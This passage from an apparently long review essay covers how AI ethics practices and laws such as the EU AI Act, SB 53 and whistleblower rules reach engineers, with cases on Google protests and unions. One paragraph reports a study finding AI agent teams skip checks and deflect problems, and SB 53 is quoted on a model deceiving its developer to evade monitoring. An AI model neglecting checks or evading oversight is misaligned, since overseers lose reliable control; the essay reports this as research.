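| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The differences in time and in new categories were statistically significant. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said the field had very little potential for social harm and listed no harms in the first task. After reading the stories, this participant called them implausible but accepted that a code generation tool could be biased towards English. The few participants who were already advocates listed similar harms whichever stories they read.

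This is stronger evidence than more interviews would be, because it compares two randomly assigned groups. Everyone first did the task without stories, so practice could explain some of the improvement within each group, but not the difference between them. The result is also more encouraging than that of the experiment in which developers who had read the ACM's code of ethics chose much the same actions as those who had not.

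However, listing more harms in a session with a researcher present does not make a product safer. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, while the three from the other group reported doing little or nothing. People who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply.

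The method might also distort priorities. In a separate check, 89% of sticky stories counted as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of ordinary ones, partly because some sticky stories were too dramatic. A team that reads mainly about shocking failures could spend its time on an unlikely disaster and miss a common but less dramatic harm. The study counted the kinds of harm people listed but did not measure how likely those harms were.

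### Training, checklists and incident reviews

Many of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend training, and several surveys name a lack of knowledge as the main obstacle. There is much less evidence of what training achieves. Most assessments of university courses in technology ethics test students' abstract reasoning, and few test whether students can foresee or handle problems in a real workplace. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, training and coaching did little for data scientists who thought the subject irrelevant. Training may work better for people who already want to test for fairness but do not understand the metrics. Some of the reviewed studies suggest these people learn a lot on the job from mentors and colleagues.

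Checklists have become more common in daily work. Early studies rarely found teams using them, but a 2024 study described data scientists and product managers rewriting the items to suit their product and adding them to their existing tools. Ali and colleagues' interviewees did not expect a checklist to correct a problem by itself, but thought it could alert an expert who would then talk to the team. If a company has no such expert, or gives that person no time, the team may just tick the boxes.

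Researchers have also tried prompts and games. One team built an add-on for JupyterLab, a coding program, that reminds data scientists to complete the ethics sections of a model card. Nahar and colleagues warn that such prompts can get people to do more at first without changing their later behaviour, and that interest in games fades as the novelty wears off.

Other researchers design tools with the people who will use them. Deng and colleagues found 19 papers that made proposals for a particular product, industry or stage of work. One group worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms while building a prototype. This approach addresses the complaint that guidance is too abstract. But people who help design a tool are likely to understand and like it better than colleagues who receive it later, so their approval doesn't show how well it will work elsewhere.

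Incident reviews are common in industries such as aviation, but Deng and colleagues say that AI development has no robust equivalent for learning from prominent failures. More companies now keep internal records that teams can review, covering users' complaints and models that failed after release. The studies do not establish whether keeping these records makes later products safer. The crane example suggests that recent accidents can make a company more willing to listen, but it is one engineer's recollection.

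The evidence for all these methods is weak. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, so hardly any of the research can separate the effect of a checklist or course from the effect of working for a company that cares enough to provide one. Changes to the job itself may last longer than appeals to individuals. For example, some companies have made good documentation part of people's performance targets, and practitioners said this kept them documenting despite the effort. But that evidence also comes mainly from interviews, and a target can reward people for completing documents that nobody uses.

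### When AI agents write the code

Deng and colleagues' search ended in August 2025, and engineering work has changed considerably since then. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Human habits therefore still matter a lot, but the figure does not show how much attention people paid, since steering could mean designing the whole change or typing a short correction.

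People can still decide what the software is for, which data it may use, which tests it must pass and who can stop its release. They also review code, which is harder when AI agents produce changes faster than anyone can read them. A reviewer who has approved 50 good changes in a day may not look closely at the next one, even if it alters how a hiring tool treats career gaps.

Unwritten habits become less reliable too. A new engineer can watch colleagues and learn that the team always compares results for men and women before a release. An agent works mainly from its instructions and the code and documents it can access, so the team needs to write the rule down or, better, build it into an automatic test. The test also covers human engineers who might skip the comparison when they are in a hurry.

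Jan Gogoll, who works on ethics in software development at the German research institute bidt, argues that coding assistants make developers' ethical responsibility more important. In his view, the assistants produce code quickly but do not understand its social or moral context, and they take no responsibility for harm. The point about understanding is debatable, because the language model in the sticky-stories study suggested harms that some data scientists had missed. His point about responsibility is stronger, because a company cannot meaningfully discipline an assistant and a rejected applicant cannot sue one, so someone at the company has to answer for what the assistant produces.

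Companies also use several agents together, which can weaken checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why such teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves problems to the others, as also happens in human groups. Agents in teams did less checking and ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

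Ali and colleagues found that some human product teams similarly treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to leave all the work to the advocates. Naming a person responsible might therefore help human teams too, but the experiment with agents cannot show that it would. Unlike an agent, a human safety lead might risk a promotion or a visa by objecting, and would also need the authority to delay a launch.

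## How does a legal duty reach the engineer who must carry it out?

Engineers seldom read statutes and usually receive a legal duty as a task in their team's work queue, after a lawyer has interpreted the law and a manager has turned that interpretation into company policy. The lawyer and the manager each pass on a shorter, more definite version of the duty, because the next person needs something to act on.

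Suppose a vendor of CV-ranking software has to apply the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. The wording in this table is invented, except for the summary of the Act.

| Stage | Version of the duty | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A person must be able to understand the output, override it and keep in mind the danger of relying on it too much | |
| Lawyer's reading | Recruiters must be able to understand and override a ranking | The danger of over-reliance, which is hard to define |
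| Company policy | Every ranking product needs an override function | The help recruiters need to see that a ranking is wrong |
| Engineer's task | Add an override button to the results page | The reason for the button |
| Completed task | The button works in testing | Whether anyone uses it |

Everyone in this example acts in good faith, and each version fairly summarizes part of the one before. But an engineer who has never heard of over-reliance may hide the button in a menu, and a tester who sees only the task has no reason to object.

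Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers at technology companies and observed how they designed products. Privacy officers tended to think about privacy in terms of whether customers could trust the company, while many engineers thought about which choices to offer users. Waldman (2020) recalls in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that these engineers often decided privacy questions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. So the officers' broader idea of privacy did not always reach the product.

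### A startup works through the AI Act

Researchers can rarely observe how a legal duty reaches engineers, because companies keep their development work private. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had access because Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the startup they studied. The startup makes software that helps industrial workers train for and carry out their tasks, and has about ten people in development and related roles. It already had ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but its developers still needed to know what a particular product must log or disclose. None of its products counted as high-risk, so the duties it was preparing for might never apply.

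Jarvers condensed the parts of the Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements, drawing on earlier advice from legal scholars. Jarvers left out duties that mainly concern a company's leaders or outside inspectors, then adapted the list to the company's work in two meetings with the chief technology officer.

The 90-minute workshop took place in November 2025, during a planning meeting that most of the team was already attending. Leadership was not willing to pay for more time. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner split into three groups and wrote down what they already did about each requirement, what the product needed and what they could do next. The whole group then placed the ideas on a chart that compared impact with effort. The researchers refined the results, agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer and put the tasks into Jira, which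 the team already used for its other work.

Some requirements matched things the team already wanted. Developers had struggled to diagnose faults because customers' descriptions were often incomplete, so they wanted a record of what the AI had done. The Act required a similar record, and one open-source tool, Langfuse, could serve both purposes. Two developers spent about 32 hours in total installing it. After a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day, because a delivery to an important customer was due. The tool was soon useful for customer support, but it did not meet every requirement of the Act. For certain high-risk systems, logs must identify the people who checked the results, but the startup's logs identified only the customer organisation. Recording individuals would have meant changing how users log in, and might have raised privacy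 concerns.

The product already met other requirements, at least in part. Its chatbot had a name and an icon that made clear it was AI, and an opening message warned users that it could make mistakes. Checking and documenting this took about two hours. The team had also designed the product so that people worked with the AI instead of handing tasks over entirely, which covered much of the requirement for human oversight.

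The developers saw little point in a third group of requirements. For the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three of them and drew diagrams of the system's architecture with their help, which took about eight hours. They rated the benefit beyond compliance as "negligible" and worried about keeping the documents up to date. They also felt they already managed risk whenever they tested or reviewed code, and thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors. Documentation and risk management were both placed in the chart's "Money Pit" section, which is for high-effort, low-impact work.

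Unclear law made this worse. One participant said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". The startup used other companies' models instead of training its own, so the team was unsure what the rules on training and test data required of it. The Act also provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small companies, but 20 months after its enactment the European Commission had not published one. If the team wrote full documentation in the meantime, it might have to do the work again.

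### Who benefits from a requirement

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a requirement seriously if it helps users or makes their own work easier, and are likely to do the minimum if it seems to help only an auditor. The amount of work does not fully explain the difference, since the welcome logging tool took four times as long as the unwelcome diagrams, although the diagrams were only part of the documentation.

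However, the developers' ratings are a poor guide to what the law should require. Outsiders need documentation most when a team is wrong about its own product, and the team is unlikely to give that possibility much weight. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight needs evidence. They suggest presenting documentation as a way for the team to understand and improve its system, which may help if the document does serve that purpose.

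The workshop seems to have changed some attitudes. One participant began to see governance less as a "necessary evil", and another had not realised how much the law and the team had in common. Four wanted developers and the governance officer to make decisions together. But seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for limited time and resources. The developers had not become legal experts either, so someone still had to translate the law for them.

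The study covers one small company whose leaders had chosen to prepare early. Jarvers designed the workshop, had a professional interest in its success and asked colleagues to put their names on the surveys, so their answers may have been kinder than they would have been to a stranger. An outside researcher helped run the session, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the company, but neither could remove this problem. The follow-up lasted only eight weeks, and no comparison team received the same tasks without a workshop. The study is therefore better evidence of how duties change on their way to developers than of whether workshops make products safer.

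### Preparing for a law that does not yet apply

Other companies have acted early, as the startup did. In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write policies, create responsible AI jobs and set aside resources before anyone can enforce the rules. The prospect of regulation also gives staff an argument that managers understand. A team that wants money to test for bias can present the work as a condition of selling in a regulated market, instead of relying on its colleagues' ethical commitment. This argument works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments.

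Deng and colleagues do not report how much budgets grew, and some companies might have spent the money anyway to please customers or avoid a scandal. The evidence supports the claim that expected laws help people win arguments inside companies, but it is not enough to estimate how much they help.

The effect also depends on whether managers believe the deadline. When the EU postponed its duties for hiring tools, a manager who had used the original date to obtain a budget may have had to defend that budget again, and may find colleagues more sceptical of the next deadline. Expected guidance can even delay work, as it did for the startup, which had reason to wait for the simplified form.

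### Staying outside the law

A company that expects a law to be expensive can also look for ways to avoid it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might do this under the AI Act. It uses the term "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, which complies with the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. Because the fines are also high, a company may prefer reducing its legal duties to ignoring them.

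Yew and colleagues group the ways a company might avoid duties under the Act by how much of the Act it escapes. The company might argue that the Act doesn't cover its product at all. It might use an exemption intended for others, such as the exemptions for scientific research and open-source software. Or it might accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties, for instance by leaving another company with the responsibilities of a provider.

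Each has a precedent in older areas of law. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but were not covered by the rules. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were looser for light trucks.

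If a company succeeds in keeping its product in a more lightly regulated category, the duty never becomes a task for its engineers. They may instead receive a design instruction meant mainly to keep the product there, perhaps without being able to tell why. A lawyer's classification can therefore affect a product before anyone discusses bias or safety with the people building it.

These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new, and courts may reject some of the arguments they describe. Changing a product to escape a duty is also not always harmful. If a vendor stops offering a chatbot for ranking job applicants because complying with the high-risk rules would be too expensive, the law has arguably worked, since the vendor has given up the risky use. The change is a problem when it alters only the product's legal label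 and leaves the risk the same. To prevent this, Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, technical standards for what counts as open source, and independent assessments in place of companies' own.

### How visible structures come to count as compliance

A company can also accept that a law applies and still change very little. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman set out an influential explanation of how this happens in the 2016 book *Working Law*, based on the federal ban on employment discrimination. Waldman summarises the theory.

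The process starts with a vague law. When Congress passed Title VII in 1964, it did not define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Personnel managers and company lawyers had to work out what the law required. Their job was to protect their employer, so they tended to treat discrimination as a risk of being sued.

These professionals created structures that outsiders could see, including anti-discrimination policies, training courses, complaint procedures and diversity offices. Other companies copied these structures. An employee with a complaint would usually go to the company's own staff, who decided what the law meant in that case. If the employee later sued, the company could cite its procedures in its defence.

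Judges gradually gave these structures more weight. At first they only mentioned that a company had a policy or a complaint procedure. Later they treated this as evidence about whether discrimination had occurred, and eventually some accepted it as sufficient proof that the company had not discriminated. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law is supposed to control shape its meaning.

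In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that simply having a complaint procedure protected an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing both that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. The Court never held that a written policy was enough, but employers then had a strong reason to set up procedures and keep records, whether or not these reduced harassment.

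Edelman and several colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to company structures over time. They were most likely to defer when the people suing had little power, and when they had to rule on features of an organisation that they could not observe. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred from a company's structures, without examining them, that it had not discriminated.

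The research shows that judges often relied on these structures without asking whether they worked, which is the central step in Edelman's theory. It does not prove that the structures decided the cases, because a judge who already considers a claim weak may mention the employer's policy as a further reason for rejecting it. Court opinions also leave out most disputes that end in a settlement.

The theory allows that some policies have an effect. A ban on discrimination can be a first step towards changing a company, and a complaint procedure can help people if the staff who run it are willing to find against a manager. The danger is that a court may treat an employer whose procedure rejects every complaint the same as one whose procedure works.

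### The same pattern in privacy law

Waldman argues that privacy law is going through a similar process, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance software, as well as product demonstrations and industry publications. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "data protection by design", but engineers cannot tell from the text what a product needs to comply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, has required "adequate" notice to consumers without defining the word. In both cases, companies' own staff have to decide what is enough.

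Clearer wording would not necessarily solve the problem. The GDPR states fairly clearly that companies must keep certain records and, in some cases, assess a product's effects on privacy. But these duties concern a process, so a company can produce the right documents without changing the product, and software vendors sell tools that make this easier. In Waldman's version of the theory, a law can therefore be weak because its aims are vague or because companies can satisfy its duties with paperwork. The AI Act contains some vague aims and some duties of this kind.

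Waldman does not accuse privacy professionals of bad faith, and says that many work hard to protect consumers. The process is less complete in privacy law than in employment law, so legislators and regulators could still reverse it. American lawmakers have shown little sign of doing so. Waldman's *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022) counted more than fifty recent proposals for comprehensive privacy laws and found that they all combined individual rights with internal compliance by companies.

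Deng and colleagues think the same may already be happening with AI. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking because they lacked the time to do them properly. An overworked team can therefore end up with symbolic compliance without anyone planning it.

### Countries where open-ended law went deeper

In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) found that the countries with the most detailed privacy rules did not have the most careful companies, and that the pattern was close to the reverse. This suggests that vague law does not always produce empty structures. They interviewed and surveyed corporate privacy officers, regulators and others in Germany, France and Spain, and compared the results with their earlier research in the United States. The European countries shared an EU directive at the time, but their regulators applied it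 differently.

Leading companies in Germany and the United States gave their privacy officers high status and a part in major decisions. They also placed trained staff in business units to raise privacy problems while products were still being developed. In Spain, privacy work mostly belonged to a central legal department. French companies varied more, but like Spanish companies, they concentrated on formal requirements such as registering their databases.

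Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to who had to work out what the law meant. The French regulator issued ever more detailed guidance on registration, and the Spanish regulator publicly punished breaches of formal rules. Companies in both countries could rely on the regulator to interpret the law. German and American companies had to decide more for themselves, so they needed their own experts.

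They also faced people who would challenge a convenient answer. In the United States, these were an active FTC, privacy campaigners and journalists, among others. State laws also forced companies to disclose data breaches. German companies above a certain size had to appoint a data protection officer, and the law protected the officer's independence and access to the company's top decision-makers. Works councils, which represent employees, also questioned how companies used personal data. Bamberger and Mulligan say that such pressure can create a "social license", which requires a company to satisfy public expectations as well as the law.

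Officers in different countries even meant different things by compliance. German officers were confident that their companies complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was impossible. A French officer who had worked with all these systems explained that they were not "speaking of the same thing". The Germans meant a continuing programme for managing privacy, while the others meant a long list of formalities.

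Bamberger and Mulligan added Britain to their research for a 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, and again found the strongest corporate practices in the two countries with more ambiguous regulation. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had conducted more than 100 interviews, some with engineers. However, the 2013 article calls its lessons tentative, and they did not design its research to measure how well any company or country protected privacy. Waldman points out that the privacy officers they interviewed were recognised leaders in the field, so other companies may have done much less. Grants from Nokia and Intel helped fund the project.

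Senior privacy officers, specialist staff and training programmes are also structures, which Edelman's theory gives us reason not to treat as proof of results. The engineers Waldman studied often had a narrower idea of privacy than their companies' privacy officers, which is a reason to take this concern seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan show that companies in some countries built privacy into more of their decisions, which is a better sign than a policy nobody reads, but they do not show that people's data was safer there.

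### What decides between the two outcomes

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, says that research is still needed on when symbolic structures might be effective. Neither vagueness nor national culture can fully explain it, because the discouraging research on employment law and the more hopeful research on privacy both cover vague legal requirements and American companies. Comparing the two bodies of research suggests some likelier explanations, though no study has tested them against each other.

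One factor is whether anyone outside the company keeps questioning its interpretation of the law. A judge in a discrimination case sees a single dispute, often long after the event, between the company and an employee with far fewer resources. A works council or an active regulator can return to the subject whenever the company changes its technology. Companies then have a reason to keep revising their practices, because last year's answer may no longer be accepted.

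The position of the person who interprets the law inside the company probably matters too. A German data protection officer had some legal protection when giving unwelcome advice, while a diversity officer without power or independence could do little about a manager who ignored the policy. The AI Act does not require companies to appoint a similarly protected officer for AI. At the startup, the governance officer could involve the developers only because the leadership was willing to give up 90 minutes of their time.

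How far a legal duty reaches engineers also depends heavily on what an authority accepts as proof of compliance. Judges deferred most to company structures when they had to rule on something they could not observe. A regulator can avoid some of this deference by asking for results as well as policies. A hiring tool's selection rates, for instance, are fairly easy to check. Deng and colleagues recommend rules that make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. Companies could write empty justifications too, but test results recorded before and after a model change would be harder to fake than a committee's minutes.

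The AI Act also writes a form of deference into the law by presuming conformity for systems that follow a harmonised standard. This is less of a problem if the standard includes a demanding test of the system. If the standard mainly covers how the company organises its work, inspectors could repeat the judges' mistake.

In the CV-ranking example, an inspector who asks only whether recruiters can override a ranking will be satisfied by the button, but one who asks for the logs may learn that recruiters used it twice in a year. That could mean the rankings were good, recruiters trusted them too much, or they couldn't find the button. To investigate which it was, the engineers would need to know why the law required a button.

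## Can engineers change their company, and companies the law?

Legal duties usually reach engineers through their company, but engineers can also influence their company, and companies can influence the law. Engineers can petition their managers, join a union, resign publicly or report their employer to the authorities. Companies can help write the standards a law relies on, lobby against its stricter clauses and pay for election campaigns.

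### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. The press revealed the contract in March 2018. According to Fortune (2018), more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned. The extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) include a moral argument, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and a commercial one, that Maven would damage the company's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

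On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that there would be no further contract for Maven. However, The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on the project until March 2019 and had not promised to refuse other military work. Later that month Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest affected Google's conduct more than it limited the military.

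Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Google said it made the change because democracies should lead in AI and companies and governments should work together on national security. The staff who had won the pledge had no legal means of keeping it in place.

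### Why a similar protest failed in 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful" purpose. About 600 employees, and later around 1,000, signed a letter against the deal. This time Google did not back down. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) writes that the company told staff it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue.

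The contract states that Google's technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI added that Google would have to remove any technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

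Current and former employees gave Fortune several reasons for their loss of influence. Layoffs had made people more worried about their jobs, and companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, according to Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over that project. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new contract because Google had never clearly announced it. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could also argue that its contract was not unusual.

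General-purpose AI has also made protest harder. Maven was a separate project, so Google could decline to renew it and engineers could refuse to work on it. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so people who improve it for students or hospitals may also be improving it for the military. An engineer who objects to one customer cannot easily refuse only the work that helps that customer.

Public exposure can still work, especially when a company appears to have broken one of its own rules. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel for more than a year. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off the unit's access to some services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance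 of civilians. By then it had also dismissed several of the protesters. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, so it is hard to say how much the staff campaign contributed. But the employees did not have to persuade the company to adopt a new principle.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's British staff decided that petitions were not enough. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the company voted on whether to ask Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite. The CWU said 98% were in favour (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Employees outside the CWU had no vote, so the figure reflects only its members' views.

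The unions want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would address a weakness of earlier protests, when employees who objected to a project might have had to choose between doing the work and leaving.

Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout, while the CWU's John Chadfield complained of "an administrative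 box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new right of access in British law also led Google to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. But winning a ballot would not necessarily give staff a say over military contracts. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has already argued that the law limits bargaining in this way. The unions would have to use their stronger position to negotiate a wider agreement.

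Steinhorn's interviewees believe they can do this because their skills are scarce. They say that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has not had layoffs in years, and that AI models need constant maintenance, so a strike could be costly. By contrast, current and former Google employees told Fortune that layoffs had weakened them. Both accounts may be right, since a leading DeepMind researcher is harder to replace than most engineers, and layoffs at the rest of Google can still frighten people. The more optimistic account comes from union supporters, and its publisher, The Worker Agency, works on labour campaigns. In 2024 Google also dismissed about 50 employees elsewhere in the company after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

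### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Employees who leave can speak more freely, unless they have agreed not to. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

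The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them did not give their names. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
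- allow open criticism while protecting trade secrets;
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This objection is stronger in AI than in a field like food production, which already has detailed laws.

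The dispute about gag clauses returned in 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. After returning from maternity leave in 2025, she urged colleagues to oppose Project Nimbus. She said managers refused to discuss it in a team meeting and that the company deleted messages in which she linked to articles containing the word "genocide". She stopped work after the Pentagon deal and resigned in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who resigned over fears about what AI might do in the future.

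Liguori then criticised Google in public despite a lifelong clause forbidding it. She had been prepared to lose her job, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google also said it would ease the terms for new employees. As at OpenAI two years earlier, publicity led the company to make a quick concession over a contract it could easily change. Liguori's campaign did not end either military contract.

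### What whistleblower laws protect

California adopted part of the Right to Warn in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer may not use a policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting serious risks, or punish them for doing so. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

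Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, such incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI considers it unclear exactly who is covered. An engineer on a safety team probably is, but one who notices the same danger while repairing a server may not be.

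Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the whistleblower every month on the investigation's findings and any action taken, and inform directors and officers at least quarterly, except those the whistleblower accuses. Tech Policy Press, which describes these rules, argues that the law "misses the mark". One concern is that legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, although contractors may test models and see the same problems as employees.

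The EU protects more kinds of people. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The main proposal for a US national law is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | EU directive | US federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, with wider protection for those who handle safety risks | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
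| What they may report | Breaches of the act; for covered employees, also specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in other listed fields | Breaches of federal law on AI, security flaws, and failure to deal with serious dangers |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | The company or an authority; the public under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor |
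| Protection from reprisals | Ban on retaliation and gag contracts; legal fees for a successful claimant | Ban on retaliation; the employer must show it had another reason | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

In the EU, a company that dismisses an engineer shortly after a whistleblowing report has to show that it acted for some other reason. This rule is important because employers rarely admit to punishing whistleblowers. An engineer in the EU can also go to the press if the company and the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. California's list of who can receive a report does not include journalists.

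All these laws leave gaps where conduct is harmful but legal. SB 53 covers more than most, including some dangers that break no law, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who thinks a hiring tool treats women unfairly would have to find a breach of discrimination law to report. The EU directive covers only breaches of EU law, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

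Neither law would therefore cover Liguori's complaint well, even if she worked in California or Paris. British law protects reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, and a contract cannot remove that protection. But it often would not cover an employee's opinion that a lawful contract is immoral. Employees with such concerns depend on their company's tolerance, a union or being able to afford to leave.

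### How company policies became law

Companies influence lawmakers partly by showing them what is possible. Before any law required frontier safety frameworks, three leading developers had written their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish one. Legislators could then require what companies had already agreed to do.

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, went further than the later SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Under SB 53, which followed in 2025, large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish their safety protocols, according to a summary from the California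 Legislature (2025). They can still weaken these protocols, but they must publish any significant change within 30 days and explain why they made it.

The EU reached a similar result through its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework that sets out risk levels and the safeguards each one requires, then give it to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can object to a weak framework, whereas California mostly judges developers by the standards they set for themselves.

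Supporters of this approach can point out that companies know which tests are feasible and which safeguards stop real attacks. If legislators had invented the frameworks themselves in 2022, they might have required tests that were useless a year later. A rule based on existing practice also makes it hard for a company to claim that it can't comply.

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the law for their own benefit. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen said companies gain influence through agenda-setting, by deciding which problems policymakers think about and which solutions look realistic. Frontier safety frameworks may be an example, because they draw attention away from discrimination, which companies were already causing and could be liable for. The interviews document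 the experts' concerns but do not measure how often capture occurs.

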